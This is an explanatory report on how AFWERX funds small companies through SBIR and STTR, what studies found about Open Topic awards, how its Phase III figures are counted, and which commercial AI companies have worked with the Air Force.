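# How AFWERX brings commercial AI companies into the US Air Force

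## What AFWERX is and how it pays small companies

AFWERX is the office that pays small companies to adapt commercial technology for the US Air Force and Space Force. It belongs to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which puts AFWERX's budget at $1.4 billion a year. Most of that money comes through two programs created by Congress, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) in 1982 and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) in 1992. The largest research agencies must reserve 3.2 percent of the research money they spend outside their own laboratories for SBIR and 0.45 percent for STTR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). A company funded through STTR has to share the work with a research institution such as a university.

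The Air Force wanted such an office because technology startups rarely sold to it. After decades of mergers, a few large contractors built most of its aircraft and weapons. Officials wrote detailed requirements years before a product could reach a unit, and the contractors built to them. That worked better for fighter jets than for software that changes every month. A startup needed people who understood military contracting and enough cash to last until someone signed a contract, so most looked for other customers. When AFWERX opened its first office, Fox News reported in *Air Force innovation hub looks to help tech start-ups* that an idea could wait years for approval and be almost obsolete by the time it was approved.

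### Origins and size

Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson announced AFWERX on July 21, 2017, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. According to *Air Force opens doors to universities, small businesses and entrepreneurs to boost innovation* (U.S. Air Force, 2017), the model came from Special Operations Command, and AFWERX aimed to give outside problem solvers small sums with little bureaucracy. *Air Force, UNLV to foster cost-saving innovations* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2017) described a $2 million national program with a storefront at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

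AFWERX did not run SBIR at first. A separate AFRL center did, even after the Air Force began in 2018 to spend SBIR money on competitions open to any idea. AFWERX's *General FAQs* (2023) date the office's move into AFRL, and the transfer of SBIR and STTR to it, to September 2020. The first year of the new structure was 2021, according to AFWERX (2022), and it joined five organizations:

- the SBIR/STTR office
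- AFVentures, which deals with companies
- the original AFWERX, now Spark, which develops ideas from serving airmen
- Agility Prime, now Prime, which began with electric aircraft
- SpaceWERX, the Space Force division

AFWERX says on its page *Get Funded* that it has awarded more than 9,400 SBIR and STTR contracts since 2020, worth $7.47 billion in total, or an average of a little under $800,000 each. Clouse (2026) reported for the Air Force Research Laboratory, in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*, that AFWERX awarded more than 1,000 contracts worth $1.37 billion in fiscal 2025. Of the 3,379 companies in AFWERX's portfolio since 2019, 45 percent were new to government.

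### From feasibility study to purchase

An applicant must be a for-profit US business with no more than 500 employees. In the two fiscal years before April 2026, AFWERX received roughly 10,000 to 12,000 proposals a year and made 1,200 to 1,800 awards, according to its *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026).

Phase I now pays up to $323,000 for a feasibility study lasting up to six months. By the end, the company must have shown that its idea has technical merit, could meet a need somewhere in the Air Force or Space Force, and has commercial potential. In the early open competitions, a company got up to $50,000 and three months, which it spent "essentially looking for Air Force and other customers", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

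The search for a customer mattered because Phase II, which pays for a prototype, requires one. Phase II now offers up to $2.1 million and can last up to 24 months. The company has to develop and demonstrate its prototype with two partners in the service. The customer is the organization that would buy and maintain the product, and the end user is the organization that would use it. In an open competition, both sign a Customer Memorandum before the company applies. Two different people must sign, though they may work in the same organization. AFWERX stresses that the memorandum is not binding and that signers need no particular rank. A signed memorandum suggests that two officials are interested, but it is weak evidence that either has money to spend.

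Companies can skip Phase I and apply for Direct-to-Phase II if their technology has already been through a feasibility study outside SBIR. This suits a firm with a working commercial product, but the firm must already have its customer, its end user and the signed memorandum when it applies.

Phase III is any later contract that derives from, extends or completes the earlier work. It includes no SBIR money and is paid for from another budget, most often the customer's, so a company cannot apply to AFWERX for one. AFWERX describes Phase III as a "sole source authority", which means a contracting officer may give the work directly to the company without inviting rival bids. Under federal rules, the competition for the earlier award counts in place of a new one, even if the company has won only a Phase I award. For a young company this right can be worth more than the research money, since it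 removes a round of bidding against far larger contractors.

Lumena, which makes a walk-in booth for stress training, has gone through all three phases. According to AFWERX's *About Us*, the company began with a $50,000 Phase I study, won a $1.5 million Phase II contract in 2020 and received a $1.8 million follow-on award in 2024. Between 2022 and 2025 it also received 21 Phase III contracts from Air Force and Space Force organizations, worth about $2.75 million in total, or about $131,000 each on average. AFWERX had spent about $3.35 million on developing the booth, more than the services had so far spent on buying it.

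### Open and Conventional topics

Companies enter this sequence by answering a "topic", the published call for proposals. In a Conventional topic, which AFWERX now calls a Specific Topic, an Air Force organization defines the problem and the product it wants. One example in AFWERX's *Post-Reauthorization Update & Path Forward* (2026) is "Autonomous Leader-Follower UAS Formation for Enhanced Mission Resilience and Reduced Operator Workload" (UAS are uncrewed aircraft). A company that answers this call can choose how to make drones follow a leader, but it cannot propose a different product. It has a customer from the start, because the organization that wrote the topic wants the result.

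In an Open Topic, the company proposes both the technology and its military use, and evaluators judge technical merit, defense need and commercial potential. AFWERX's *FY2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes the example of Varda Space Industries, a startup that planned to manufacture products in orbit and had a capsule to bring them back to Earth. In August 2021, Varda won a first SBIR contract to study whether the capsule could serve hypersonic research as it re-entered the atmosphere. An official writing requirements for a hypersonic test vehicle would have had little reason to ask for a capsule that returns products from orbit. In November 2024, Varda announced a Phase III contract with AFRL worth up to $48.8 million.

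In return for that freedom, an Open Topic company must find its own sponsor, and it may not find one. In fiscal 2024 AFWERX made 1,002 Open Topic awards worth about $590 million and 588 Conventional awards worth about $518 million. Of the year's 233 newcomers to defense work, 195 came in through Open Topics. In April 2026 AFWERX said it was replacing the traditional Open Topic with a "focused" one, in which it names a gap in the services' capabilities and companies may offer different ways to fill it. It also expected to publish fewer Open Topics.

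### STRATFI, TACFI and matching money

A Phase II contract ends with a prototype, and an Air Force office that likes the prototype may have no money for it until a later budget. People in defense procurement call this gap the "valley of death". AFWERX has two larger follow-on awards for companies in this position. A Tactical Funding Increase (TACFI) provides $375,000 to $2 million of SBIR or STTR money over up to 24 months. A Strategic Funding Increase (STRATFI) provides $3 million to $15 million over up to 48 months. Those limits still applied in December 2026.

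TACFI and STRATFI both require matching funds, which is money from another government office or a private investor. TACFI requires one matching dollar for each SBIR dollar. AFWERX's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two options for STRATFI, in which each SBIR dollar needs either two dollars from other government budgets, or one government dollar and two private ones. Free labor and equipment do not count. With the maximum of $15 million in SBIR money, a STRATFI project using the second option can total $60 million, and companies often announce the total rather than the SBIR portion. Starfish Space, which builds satellite-servicing spacecraft, won a $37.5 million STRATFI contract in 2024, of which SBIR could have supplied no more than $15 million.

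Only a government official can submit the application, so the sponsor has to do more than sign a memorandum. For STRATFI, the customer must be a high-level organization, such as the office of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of purchasing programs. The organization's head or a deputy must sign, and the signer must be at least a colonel or the civilian equivalent. The application must also explain how the service would buy the product under Phase III, according to AFWERX's *Notice of Opportunity* (2025). The company must have an active Phase II contract or have finished one within two years, and it can receive only one STRATFI in its lifetime.

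*AFWERX, SpaceWERX announce Strategic Funding Increase selections at South by Southwest* (Clouse, 2024) lists 20 companies that AFWERX chose in March 2024, including EpiSys Science for its Tactical AI project. The planned funding combined $241 million of SBIR and STTR money with $466 million from other government budgets and $257 million from private investors. AFWERX's annual report gives the same totals. Each SBIR or STTR dollar would come with about $1.93 of other government money and $1.07 of private money. The companies would receive an average of about $12 million each in SBIR and STTR money, close to the ceiling.

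(A version of the announcement by Dennis (2024), under the same title, omits four of the companies and gives lower totals: $193 million, $419 million and $187 million.)

These sums exceed the minimum. If every project had matched at exactly the required ratio, the $257 million of private money would have gone with $128.5 million from SBIR and $128.5 million from government. The remaining $112.5 million of SBIR money would have needed $225 million of government money. The government total would then have been $353.5 million, but the plan has $466 million, so at least some of the funders offered more than they had to.

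AFWERX allows a Phase III contract from the previous six months to count as matching, so part of a match can be a purchase that an office had already decided on. SBIR money therefore did not necessarily attract all the matching money. AFWERX reports that 84 percent of STRATFI companies and 69 percent of TACFI companies have reached Phase III, but some of the STRATFI companies may already have had a Phase III contract when they won. A STRATFI company also needs a senior sponsor and a purchasing plan before it can win. Many of these companies would probably have found a buyer anyway, though the percentages do not show how many.

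AFWERX pays these companies through contracts, not grants, and takes no shares in them. Each company agrees to do specified work and gets paid as it delivers. AFWERX advertises the money as "nondilutive", meaning that the founders give up no ownership to get it. In 2023 AFWERX wrote that its SBIR operation "acts like a venture capital organization", but the Air Force receives only the work it paid for and does not share in the profit if a company becomes valuable. A private investor who supplies matching funds may take shares and profit from them.

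### Programs of record

A program of record is a military program with its own continuing line in the defense budget. Officials plan its funding several years ahead and ask Congress for the money each year, so a supplier can reasonably expect further orders. A Phase III contract doesn't create that expectation. It may be a single purchase from one command's operating budget, like many of Lumena's, or pay for more development, as part of Varda's does, and AFWERX counts both as transitions.

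When Congress renewed SBIR and STTR in April 2026, after a six-month lapse, it created Strategic Breakthrough awards of up to $30 million for companies that have had a Phase II contract. Other funders must match the award dollar for dollar, and at least a fifth of the match must come from Pentagon funds outside SBIR and STTR. According to the Congressional Research Service, a senior acquisition official must also commit to including the technology in a program objective memorandum, the multi-year spending plan the military uses to build its budget requests. STRATFI requires a plan for a Phase III purchase, but not this budget commitment.

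## What studies found about the open competitions begun in 2018

The Air Force held its first Open Topic in May 2018 and kept running Conventional topics alongside it. Both used the same scoring rules, which gave economists an unusual chance to compare them. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, uses the Air Force's own records, including the scores of losing companies, which the Air Force never publishes. It provides the best evidence so far on whether an Open award affects a company.

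### Comparing companies near the award line

Winners of any competition tend to do better afterwards than losers, partly because they were stronger companies to begin with. Howell and colleagues used regression discontinuity to separate the effect of the award from the strength of the company. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force ranked the proposals by total score and funded as many as its budget allowed. A company ranked just above the award line probably resembles one ranked just below it, which lost because the budget ran out. If the companies just above the line do clearly better in later years, the award is the likely reason.

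The method would fail if officials could move a favored company above the cutoff. The study found no unusual cluster of companies just above it, and no abrupt change there in any of 11 traits that companies had before applying, such as earlier patents and venture capital.

The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied for a Phase I award between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,056 applied to Open Topics and 1,227 to Conventional ones. The study tracked them until January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award. The table shows, in percentage points, how much winning changed a company's chances.

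| Later outcome | Share of all companies in the sample | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR, above $50,000 | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +12 | −0.6 |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 |
| More than one SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 |

There is no sign that Conventional awards helped companies with contracts, investment or patents, though the negative estimates are too uncertain to show that the awards did harm. The awards did make a company more likely to win further SBIR awards. Officials dislike this pattern because some firms depend on SBIR contracts and never sell a product. The estimate is imprecise in the main sample, but the same pattern appears in data from 2003 to 2016, where it is measured more precisely.

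Open winners got these results with less money, receiving about $50,000 for three months' work compared with about $150,000 for nine months in the Conventional program. The researchers think the search for a military customer matters more than the cash. A startup that finds one can show investors that a very large buyer is interested and can approach other parts of the military. About half of the winners' later defense contracts came from outside the Air Force.

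The direction of the result on defense contracts is more certain than its size. The gap between Open and Conventional awards is 20 points, but the standard error is 9.6, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 39. Including all 21,365 proposals since 2003 reduced the gap to 9.4 points and made the estimate more precise. All the Open companies in the main sample came from only six competitions.

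### Did Open Topics only attract different companies?

Open applicants were more often startups than Conventional applicants were. Almost 10 percent already had venture capital, compared with 2 percent of Conventional applicants, and more worked in or around San Francisco, Boston and New York. The study compares Open winners with Open losers, so this difference alone can't explain the result. But an award might do more for a startup than for an established contractor. In that case, the Air Force could have achieved the same result by keeping its detailed topics and inviting more startups to answer them.

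Adjusting for each company's age, size and field of technology barely changed the results. The gain in defense contracts was clearer among the older companies in the sample than among the younger ones, the opposite of what one would expect if startups explained it.

The researchers also compared loosely and narrowly written topics within the Conventional program. They used software to measure how much the proposals for each topic differed, and treated wide variation as a sign that the topic was loosely written. Winning a loosely written topic increased a company's later patenting more than winning a narrow one. The difference was weaker for defense contracts, and was not statistically significant after they adjusted for company traits.

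The most persuasive check covers 507 companies that had applied to Conventional topics before trying an Open one, so they were not newcomers whom only an Open Topic could reach. Winning an Open award still raised their chance of a later defense contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was smaller and uncertain, so the type of applicant probably explains part of that result.

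The method is most reliable for companies close to the award line, although similar effects appeared further from it. About half the proposals won in the Open competitions studied. By fiscal 2023 the Pentagon was accepting only 16 percent of Open proposals, so a company near the line now has outscored a much larger share of applicants, and an award may help it more or less than it helped the companies studied.

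The study also tracks companies rather than products, so if a company studied a sensor with SBIR money and later sold the Navy something unrelated, the sale counts as adoption. Anduril, the authors' example of a newcomer, won its first federal contract through an Open Topic in 2019, but the later contracts they cite may not have grown out of that award. The results cover every kind of technology, with no separate estimate for AI.

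Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. Their ties to the government are a reason to look closely at the checks. The checks are extensive, and the authors have published their code.

### What government reviewers added

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Small Business Research Programs* (2022) that about 43 percent of 1,001 companies with Open awards had no earlier federal contract, compared with 14 percent of 771 with Conventional awards. The Air Force also issued Phase I Open awards 108 to 126 days faster on average than Conventional ones in fiscal 2019 and 2020. For later contracts and investment, GAO cited an April 2021 study, apparently the first version of the paper by Howell and colleagues, which was released that year. GAO's report should therefore not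 count as a second confirmation of their result.

The Air Force was still issuing Open awards faster than Conventional ones in fiscal 2023. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) found that it issued 98 percent of Open awards within the recommended 180 days, but only 36 percent of Conventional ones. Pentagon officials said that AFWERX sets aside time for its own contracting staff to work only on Open awards, while the organization that sponsors a Conventional topic must issue the award itself. Much of the difference in speed may therefore come from who handles the contracting. The Air Force could probably speed up Conventional awards by setting aside contracting staff time for them too, without changing the topics.

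In its 2022 report, GAO also criticized the Air Force's data. A congressional committee had asked whether more women-owned businesses were taking part, but the Air Force's 2021 impact report didn't cover this, and its figures on company size and disadvantaged ownership were not reliably up to date. The Air Force has since dealt with both problems, and GAO has closed its recommendations.

A larger gap in the evidence is whether Open or Conventional awards led to more sales. GAO concluded in 2025 that Phase III data were too limited and unreliable to tell. The federal contract database has a field for marking a Phase III contract, but filling it in is optional. GAO could measure only progress from Phase I to Phase II, and across the Pentagon Conventional awards were more likely to advance. This is only weak evidence against Open Topics, because reaching Phase II does not mean a company has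 made a sale, and Howell and colleagues found no effect of winning a Phase II award on later outcomes.

Outside the Air Force study, topics labeled "open" are not always broad. Congress required every Pentagon component with an SBIR program to hold at least one open competition a year from fiscal 2023. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2024) found that five of the 12 components issued "open" topics that were no broader than their conventional ones. A narrow topic labeled "open" may not produce the effects that Howell and colleagues measured. The "focused" Open Topics that AFWERX announced in 2026 may not produce them either if AFWERX defines each gap too tightly.

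A National Academies committee concluded in *DOD's SBIR/STTR Processes* (2026) that open competitions bring in new firms and seem to work better in large services such as the Air Force. Smaller agencies told the committee that they received more proposals than they could review and struggled to find qualified evaluators. Many of the ideas matched no known military need, so no office was waiting to buy the result. The committee relied mainly on interviews with program managers and cited Howell and colleagues for the effect on technology adoption.

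### The critics' case

The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC) represents small technology companies and wants most SBIR money to go to Conventional topics. At the Air Force's request, it commented on the 2021 draft of the Howell study, arguing that Open winners attracted venture capital because many already had it. This would be a fair objection to a simple comparison of Open and Conventional winners, but the study compares companies on either side of the same award line. The published version also adjusts for earlier venture capital, and the effect remains.

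The council also pointed out that, in the draft's data, Conventional applicants later won defense contracts about twice as often as Open applicants. That is true, but many Conventional applicants were established contractors who would have won such contracts without the award, and the study estimates how much the award added to an applicant's chances.

The council makes a stronger argument when it says that investment and patents are poor measures of military success. It thinks the real test is whether a program manager chooses to spend money on a Phase III contract. It calculated that Air Force Phase III funding fell by about a third, from $542 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2020 to $359 million in the same months of fiscal 2021. In the 2021 period, only 12 of 144 companies with recent Direct-to-Phase II awards received Phase III contracts.

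These figures show that few purchases had followed by mid-2021, but not that Open Topics caused the fall. Phase III contracts can come years after the original award, so the totals for both years included work that began under the older system. The council itself argued that awards from 2017 to 2019 had not had time to mature, an objection that also applies to its own figures.

The council also objected to the right to a Phase III contract without rival bids. That right rests on the earlier competition, but the council argued that an Open Topic winner may have faced no one else trying to solve the same problem. GAO's 2025 report gives some support for this argument, citing a Department of Homeland Security official who said that an open competition would probably bring only one proposal for any particular problem. Open applicants do compete hard for funding, but a buyer can't learn from that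 whether another company could do the job better or more cheaply.

The council also objected that the Air Force was devoting 80 percent of the program to Open Topics and STRATFI. The balance has since shifted. The Air Force Materiel Command later quoted AFWERX's director as saying that Open Topics took 35 percent of AFWERX's budget, and in fiscal 2024 Conventional awards were worth almost as much as Open ones.

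Sizemore, McCarthy and Aiken (2024), three Air Force contracting officials, surveyed companies and procurement staff for their master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School, *SBIR/STTR Commercialization Phase III*. They reported that, after the prototype, companies struggled to find a sponsor with money, and that some contracting officers did not understand SBIR rules.

Privoro, which makes a security system for smartphones, had strong support for its project, but the project still failed. The company had a STRATFI agreement worth about $36 million, roughly half of it from private investors. Then its senior Air Force sponsor moved to another job, the acting replacement had less influence, and two partner agencies spent their money on the COVID-19 pandemic instead. The government did not fund the next year of the contract. Privoro later sold its product to the National Nuclear Security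 Administration and US Special Operations Command, but the offices that had paid for the development got nothing from it.

Sizemore and colleagues set out to study failures and relied on people who chose to answer, so they could identify obstacles but not how common each one was. One of the three researchers and one of their advisers worked at AFWERX, which makes their criticism of its records more credible. They called AFWERX's Phase III numbers "somewhat notional" because the office depends on customers and companies to report new contracts. They recommended adding a field to the federal database to link each Phase III contract to the earlier award.

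### What the $8.1 billion counts

AFWERX's most impressive figure is also a Phase III total. Clouse reported that in fiscal 2025 the program achieved 438 Phase III transitions "valued at $8.1 billion". The program awarded about $1.4 billion in SBIR and STTR contracts that year, so customers appeared to be spending almost six dollars for every dollar of research money.

AFWERX reported 470 Phase III transitions worth $1.44 billion for fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2025, the number of transitions fell by 7 percent, but their total value rose more than fivefold, and the average value per transition rose from about $3 million to $18.5 million. The fiscal 2025 total is even larger than the $7.5 billion that AFWERX had reported for all Phase III contracts from its founding through fiscal 2024. A few very large contracts, or a change in how AFWERX counts, would explain this increase better than a general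 rise in purchases.

It is also unclear whether AFWERX counts transitions by company or by contract. Its fiscal 2024 report describes the 470 as companies in the summary, but elsewhere compares them with 420 contracts from the previous year. One company can hold many contracts. Lumena, which makes the stress-training booth, received 21 in about three years. If AFWERX counts contracts, the 438 transitions could belong to far fewer than 438 companies.

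The stated value of Phase III awards may also overstate spending. Many are indefinite-delivery contracts, which let military offices place orders over several years up to a maximum, and the government may spend far less than that maximum. Firestorm Labs, a drone company, won a Phase III contract of this kind worth up to $100 million. GovConWire (2024) dated it to December 2024, which falls in fiscal 2025, and said the work could continue until December 2031. Defense Daily reported that the Air Force committed $5,000 when it made the award. If AFWERX counted the maximum, this contract added $100 million to the fiscal 2025 total.

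One company can also add substantially to the total. The software firm Rise8 had the ceiling on its AFWERX contract raised from $100 million to $499 million in 2025, according to AFWERX. That increase equals about 5 percent of the $8.1 billion. At Lumena's average of $131,000, 438 contracts would total only $57 million. Phase III money was also concentrated in fiscal 2020 and 2021, when five STRATFI winners had Phase III contracts worth $87 million, of which Anduril held $73 million, according to SBTC's figures.

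AFLCMC's *Astute financial management leads to $82.9 billion Fiscal Year 2025 execution* gives a much lower official count, $2.85 billion in new Phase III contracts for Air Force Materiel Command, AFRL's parent organization. Both figures may be correct, since buyers outside the command and higher ceilings on existing contracts could each explain part of the gap. But the $2.85 billion still doesn't measure money spent, and no published breakdown reconciles it with the $8.1 billion.

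Clouse also reported a 35 percent "transition rate" to funding from Air Force and Space Force customers. Dividing the year's 438 transitions by its 1,049 new contracts gives 42 percent, so AFWERX must have calculated the rate another way, which it did not explain in the announcement. Clouse presented the results as progress "from prototype to operational use", but AFWERX said that one of the year's Phase III contracts, worth $55.8 million, paid the missile startup Castelion to continue developing long-range weapons.

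## AI for maintenance, logistics, image analysis and decisions, 2019–2026

AFWERX does not appear to have published a count of its AI awards. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, reports that SpaceWERX awarded more than 300 contracts worth $510 million in fiscal 2025, but gives no separate figure for AI. The best evidence is therefore about individual companies, and it comes mostly from their press releases and AFWERX's success stories. Both favor products that did well, so they can show how far an AI product got and who paid for it, but not how often such products fail.

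### Maintenance

Predictive maintenance software searches an aircraft's records for signs that a part is likely to fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. Virtualitics, a Pasadena, California, company that grew out of Caltech research, sells such software to the Air Force. Around 2020 it won one of the first STRATFI awards, to develop predictions for Global Strike Command's bombers. According to Virtualitics, Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, called the winners "the big bets". The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center later hired the company to apply the same approach to the Minuteman III, a land-based nuclear missile.

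The larger sale came in October 2024, when Virtualitics (2024) announced a five-year Phase III contract worth more than $46 million, after three years of work with the Air Force. The software combines data on equipment condition, spare parts, staff and tools, then assigns risk levels and recommends a maintenance schedule. For example, if two aircraft need work soon but the replacement part for only one is in stock, a planner could use the schedule to start with that aircraft. The customers are wings, the units that operate the aircraft, at "numerous locations across the U.S.", according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Awards Virtualitics $46 Million To Bring AI To Weapons Maintenance*.

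The contract is good evidence that Air Force customers wanted the product, because it averages about $9 million a year, all from outside SBIR. There is much less evidence about results. The company's announcement gives no figures for breakdowns avoided or aircraft returned to service sooner.

Even accurate predictions of part failures may not help an old bomber much if mechanics can't get replacements. GAO found that the B-52 had met its goal for the share of aircraft able to fly missions in only four of 11 years, and warned that the Air Force must secure enough spare parts to keep the bomber in service.

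HTX Labs uses AI to train aircraft mechanics. Its software combines three-dimensional engine models and technical data with a conversational assistant, which guides trainees through procedures, identifies components and tracks progress. AFWERX (2026) reports that the company won a $1.25 million Phase II award in 2023 for work with the 100th Air Refueling Wing in England, using the KC-135 tanker as a test case. In 2025 AFWERX selected HTX Labs for a STRATFI of up to $5.8 million. Mechanics from the Maine Air National Guard have since used the software to practice on the KC-135's engine.

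HTX Labs has received 14 Phase I and Phase II awards since 2019, worth about $16.9 million in total. AFWERX's account mentions no Phase III contract. Units have tried the company's product, but the Air Force is still evaluating whether trainees remember more or follow procedures more accurately, and there is no published evidence that it trains mechanics better than existing methods do.

The Air Force also buys predictive maintenance software that did not start with AFWERX. DIU, the office that buys commercial prototypes for the whole Pentagon, brought in C3 AI, a California software company. C3 AI's PANDA system analyzes sensor data and maintenance records to predict failures across many types of aircraft. In May 2025 the company announced that the Air Force had raised the ceiling on its contract from $100 million to $450 million, almost ten times the value of the Virtualitics contract.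 C3 AI calls PANDA the Air Force's "system of record" for predictive maintenance, which means it is the official system for that job but not necessarily a program of record with its own budget line. SBIR money helped Virtualitics reach Air Force customers, but AFWERX was not responsible for the service's wider move to predictive maintenance.

### Logistics

Virtualitics also sells a tool that plans where to store bombs and missiles. Planners have to fit munitions into a limited number of buildings while following safety rules about which explosives can be stored together and in what quantity. This could take weeks by hand. The company says its software uses the inventory, storage space and safety limits to propose a layout in seconds.

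Virtualitics had described an earlier renewal of the contract as a Phase III award, and Global Strike Command renewed it again in October 2025. Announcing that renewal, Virtualitics (2025) said the tool had saved more than 50,000 hours of work and that one test had cleared 3,000 square feet of storage space. Six Air Force commands had tried the tool by then.

Fifty thousand hours is roughly what 24 people work in a year, so the saving would be substantial for a single planning task. But the company did not explain how it calculated the figure or how many bases it covered. Kindsvater, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, repeated the number in 2026 in *The Air and Space Force's Readiness Renaissance*, but the article appeared on the company's website and does not independently confirm the saving. The 2025 announcement quotes the command's logistics director as wanting to get the tool "into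 the hands of end-users as quickly as possible", so many of the intended users probably did not have it yet.

In July 2025 the same command gave Virtualitics an SBIR Phase II contract for another product, which plans the packages of spare parts that a unit takes when it deploys. The company already had a $46 million Phase III contract, which shows that a company can sell one product to the Air Force while research money pays for the next.

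Ditto's software is often discussed alongside AI products, but it synchronizes data rather than supplying AI. It works across phones, tablets and aircraft systems, even when they have no connection to a central server. Each device stores its own copy of the data and exchanges updates over any available link, such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or a military radio. A mechanic on a remote airfield could record a repair while offline, and a colleague's tablet would receive the entry once the two devices connected.

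The Air Force uses Pluto, one of the applications that rely on Ditto, for aircraft maintenance. In 2023, at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, airmen from the 55th Wing and other participants tested how well Pluto shared information. Ditto won a Phase II award that year and a $12.7 million STRATFI award in 2025. Later in 2025, Ditto worked with the AI company BigBear.ai during the US-Australian exercise Talisman Sabre. Ditto's software sent AI models from a command center to uncrewed vehicles, which ran them.

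On October 5, 2026, Ditto announced a $17 million contract to supply its software across US Special Operations Command. The money comes from Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT), a Pentagon program that pays for early production and is separate from AFWERX. Of the companies in this group that AFWERX selected for STRATFI in 2025, Ditto has the clearest path from that award to wide distribution. AFWERX's account includes no measured results from the trials, such as how much data got through or how much time users saved.

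### Image analysis

In image analysis, the AFWERX record contains more requests and early studies than purchases. One request concerns aerial refueling, in which a tanker crew guides a boom into the receiving aircraft. *US Air Force wants AI to assist aerial refueling* (Peck, 2026) reported that the service wanted AI to analyze video from cameras on its tankers and give crews feedback soon after a flight. *US Air Force turns to AI to solve one of its most dangerous...* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a plan to use heat maps and computer vision in training for the KC-46 tanker, partly to reduce human bias.

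Military Times published Peck's article and tagged it as an Air Force SBIR solicitation, so the project was a call for proposals in October 2026, not a system that crews already had. The Air Force had specified the product it wanted, as it does in a Conventional topic.

Another 2026 topic, listed in the contracting database HigherGov, is for AI to help the AC-130J gunship's cameras search for and track targets. It is open only to Direct-to-Phase-II applicants. Aptima, which develops AI and analytics for the military, has announced an Air Force Phase I award to detect and classify small objects in overhead images. A Phase I award is little indication of whether the Air Force will buy the software.

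Danti's software lets users search commercial and government sources, including satellite imagery, news and social media, by typing a question in ordinary language. It returns an answer with its sources. An analyst could, for instance, ask about activity at a particular port without knowing which agency holds the relevant images.

SpaceWERX gave Danti a Direct-to-Phase-II contract in 2023 and a TACFI award in 2024. During the exercise Trojan Footprint in 2026, advisers from US Special Operations Command Europe used Danti's software to answer requests for information from Georgian special forces in the field. AFWERX says the Space Force is still evaluating this kind of technology. Its account mentions no Phase III contract and gives no measure of how fast or accurate the answers were.

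### Decision support

It can be hard to say which office brought a company into the military, as the case of Accrete AI shows. Its Argus software searches publicly available material in several languages for hidden relationships and unusual behavior. Analysts can use it to find foreign investors who have concealed their influence over a military supplier, which might otherwise require tracing ownership through company records in several countries.

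DIU chose Accrete from 65 bids in 2020, according to Charleston Digital Corridor's *Accrete Wins Multi-Million Dollar AI Production Contract from The Department of Defense* (2022). Federal Times' *Accrete wins contract from Pentagon for AI threat detection software* reported that the Pentagon accepted the prototype within 15 months. In November 2022, Accrete announced a five-year production contract worth tens of millions of dollars (Accrete, 2022). In 2024, it won an Army contract for information operations, which include efforts to understand and influence what people believe.

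AFWERX selected Accrete for STRATFI in March 2025, more than two years after the production contract. Accrete (2025) put the award at $15 million and said it would extend a version of Argus that analyzes influence on social media, with coverage of more foreign platforms and better predictive models. However, according to AFRL's official announcement, *AFWERX & SpaceWERX helping small business innovators transition their technology*, the selected companies still had to agree on contracts, and funding would depend on each project's scope and matching money.

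In April 2026 Accrete announced that the Air Force would use its software to screen foreign investments and property purchases for security risks. The Marine Corps has also given it a contract without competing bids. Intelligence Community News' *Accrete wins USMC contract for Argus* describes the company as "selected" for the 2025 STRATFI but does not mention a signed agreement. If Accrete did receive the money, AFWERX helped it extend a product that the Pentagon was already buying. DIU deserves most of the credit for the first sale.

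Newer decision-support projects are at a much earlier stage. In February 2026, Navaide announced a Phase I award from the Air Force's Digital Transformation Office to test whether its AI components could support strategic decisions (Navaide, 2026).

### Obstacles for AI companies

Like other companies, AI companies struggle to find a buyer after the prototype, and their technology creates further problems. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. Most found the Pentagon an attractive but difficult customer. About 88 percent agreed that competing for a Pentagon contract took more time and effort than competing for a commercial one, and 79 percent agreed that the work itself cost more. Only about 4 percent agreed that newcomers could easily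 overcome the barriers to entry.

The survey covers the Pentagon as a whole, so it can't show whether AFWERX is easier to work with. Bowne, who was also a military lawyer assigned to an Air Force AI program, recommends wider use of "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the usual procurement rules. DIU used one of these agreements to hire Accrete. The survey answers still help explain which parts of AFWERX's process suit AI companies.

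Almost 94 percent of respondents said that contact with the end user during a contract was very or extremely important. Developers need to know what the data mean to train a useful model. For example, a maintenance record might show that a mechanic replaced a pump, but not whether the pump had failed or the mechanic had removed it to reach something else. AFWERX's requirement for a named end user should help, though a signed memorandum does not guarantee access to the data.

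The data may also be spread across several systems that were not designed to work together. Virtualitics had to combine separate maintenance, inventory and operational records for Global Strike Command. Beast Code, which makes planning software for the Space Force's launch sites, had a similar problem. It interviewed staff from several squadrons and offices to learn what information they needed, then built its application to draw on existing systems rather than replace them. This work can take up much of a project before any model makes a prediction.

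According to the AC-130J topic, export-control law may restrict foreign nationals from working on the project because of the technical data involved. This could seriously constrain an AI startup that has hired engineers from abroad.

About 84 percent of the companies said that freedom to revise the product during a contract was very or extremely important. AI developers often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it, and then have to change the data or the design. Bowne argues that standard contracts make this difficult because they fix the work in advance. An Open Topic gives a company more freedom to choose its product at the start, but the resulting SBIR award is still a contract for specified work.

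Retraining also complicates ownership. The government's rights to software can depend on who paid to develop it. If a company trains a model with its own money and then retrains it on Air Force data under a contract, the two sides may disagree about which version the government helped pay for. About 83 percent of respondents said the ability to negotiate intellectual property rights was very or extremely important.

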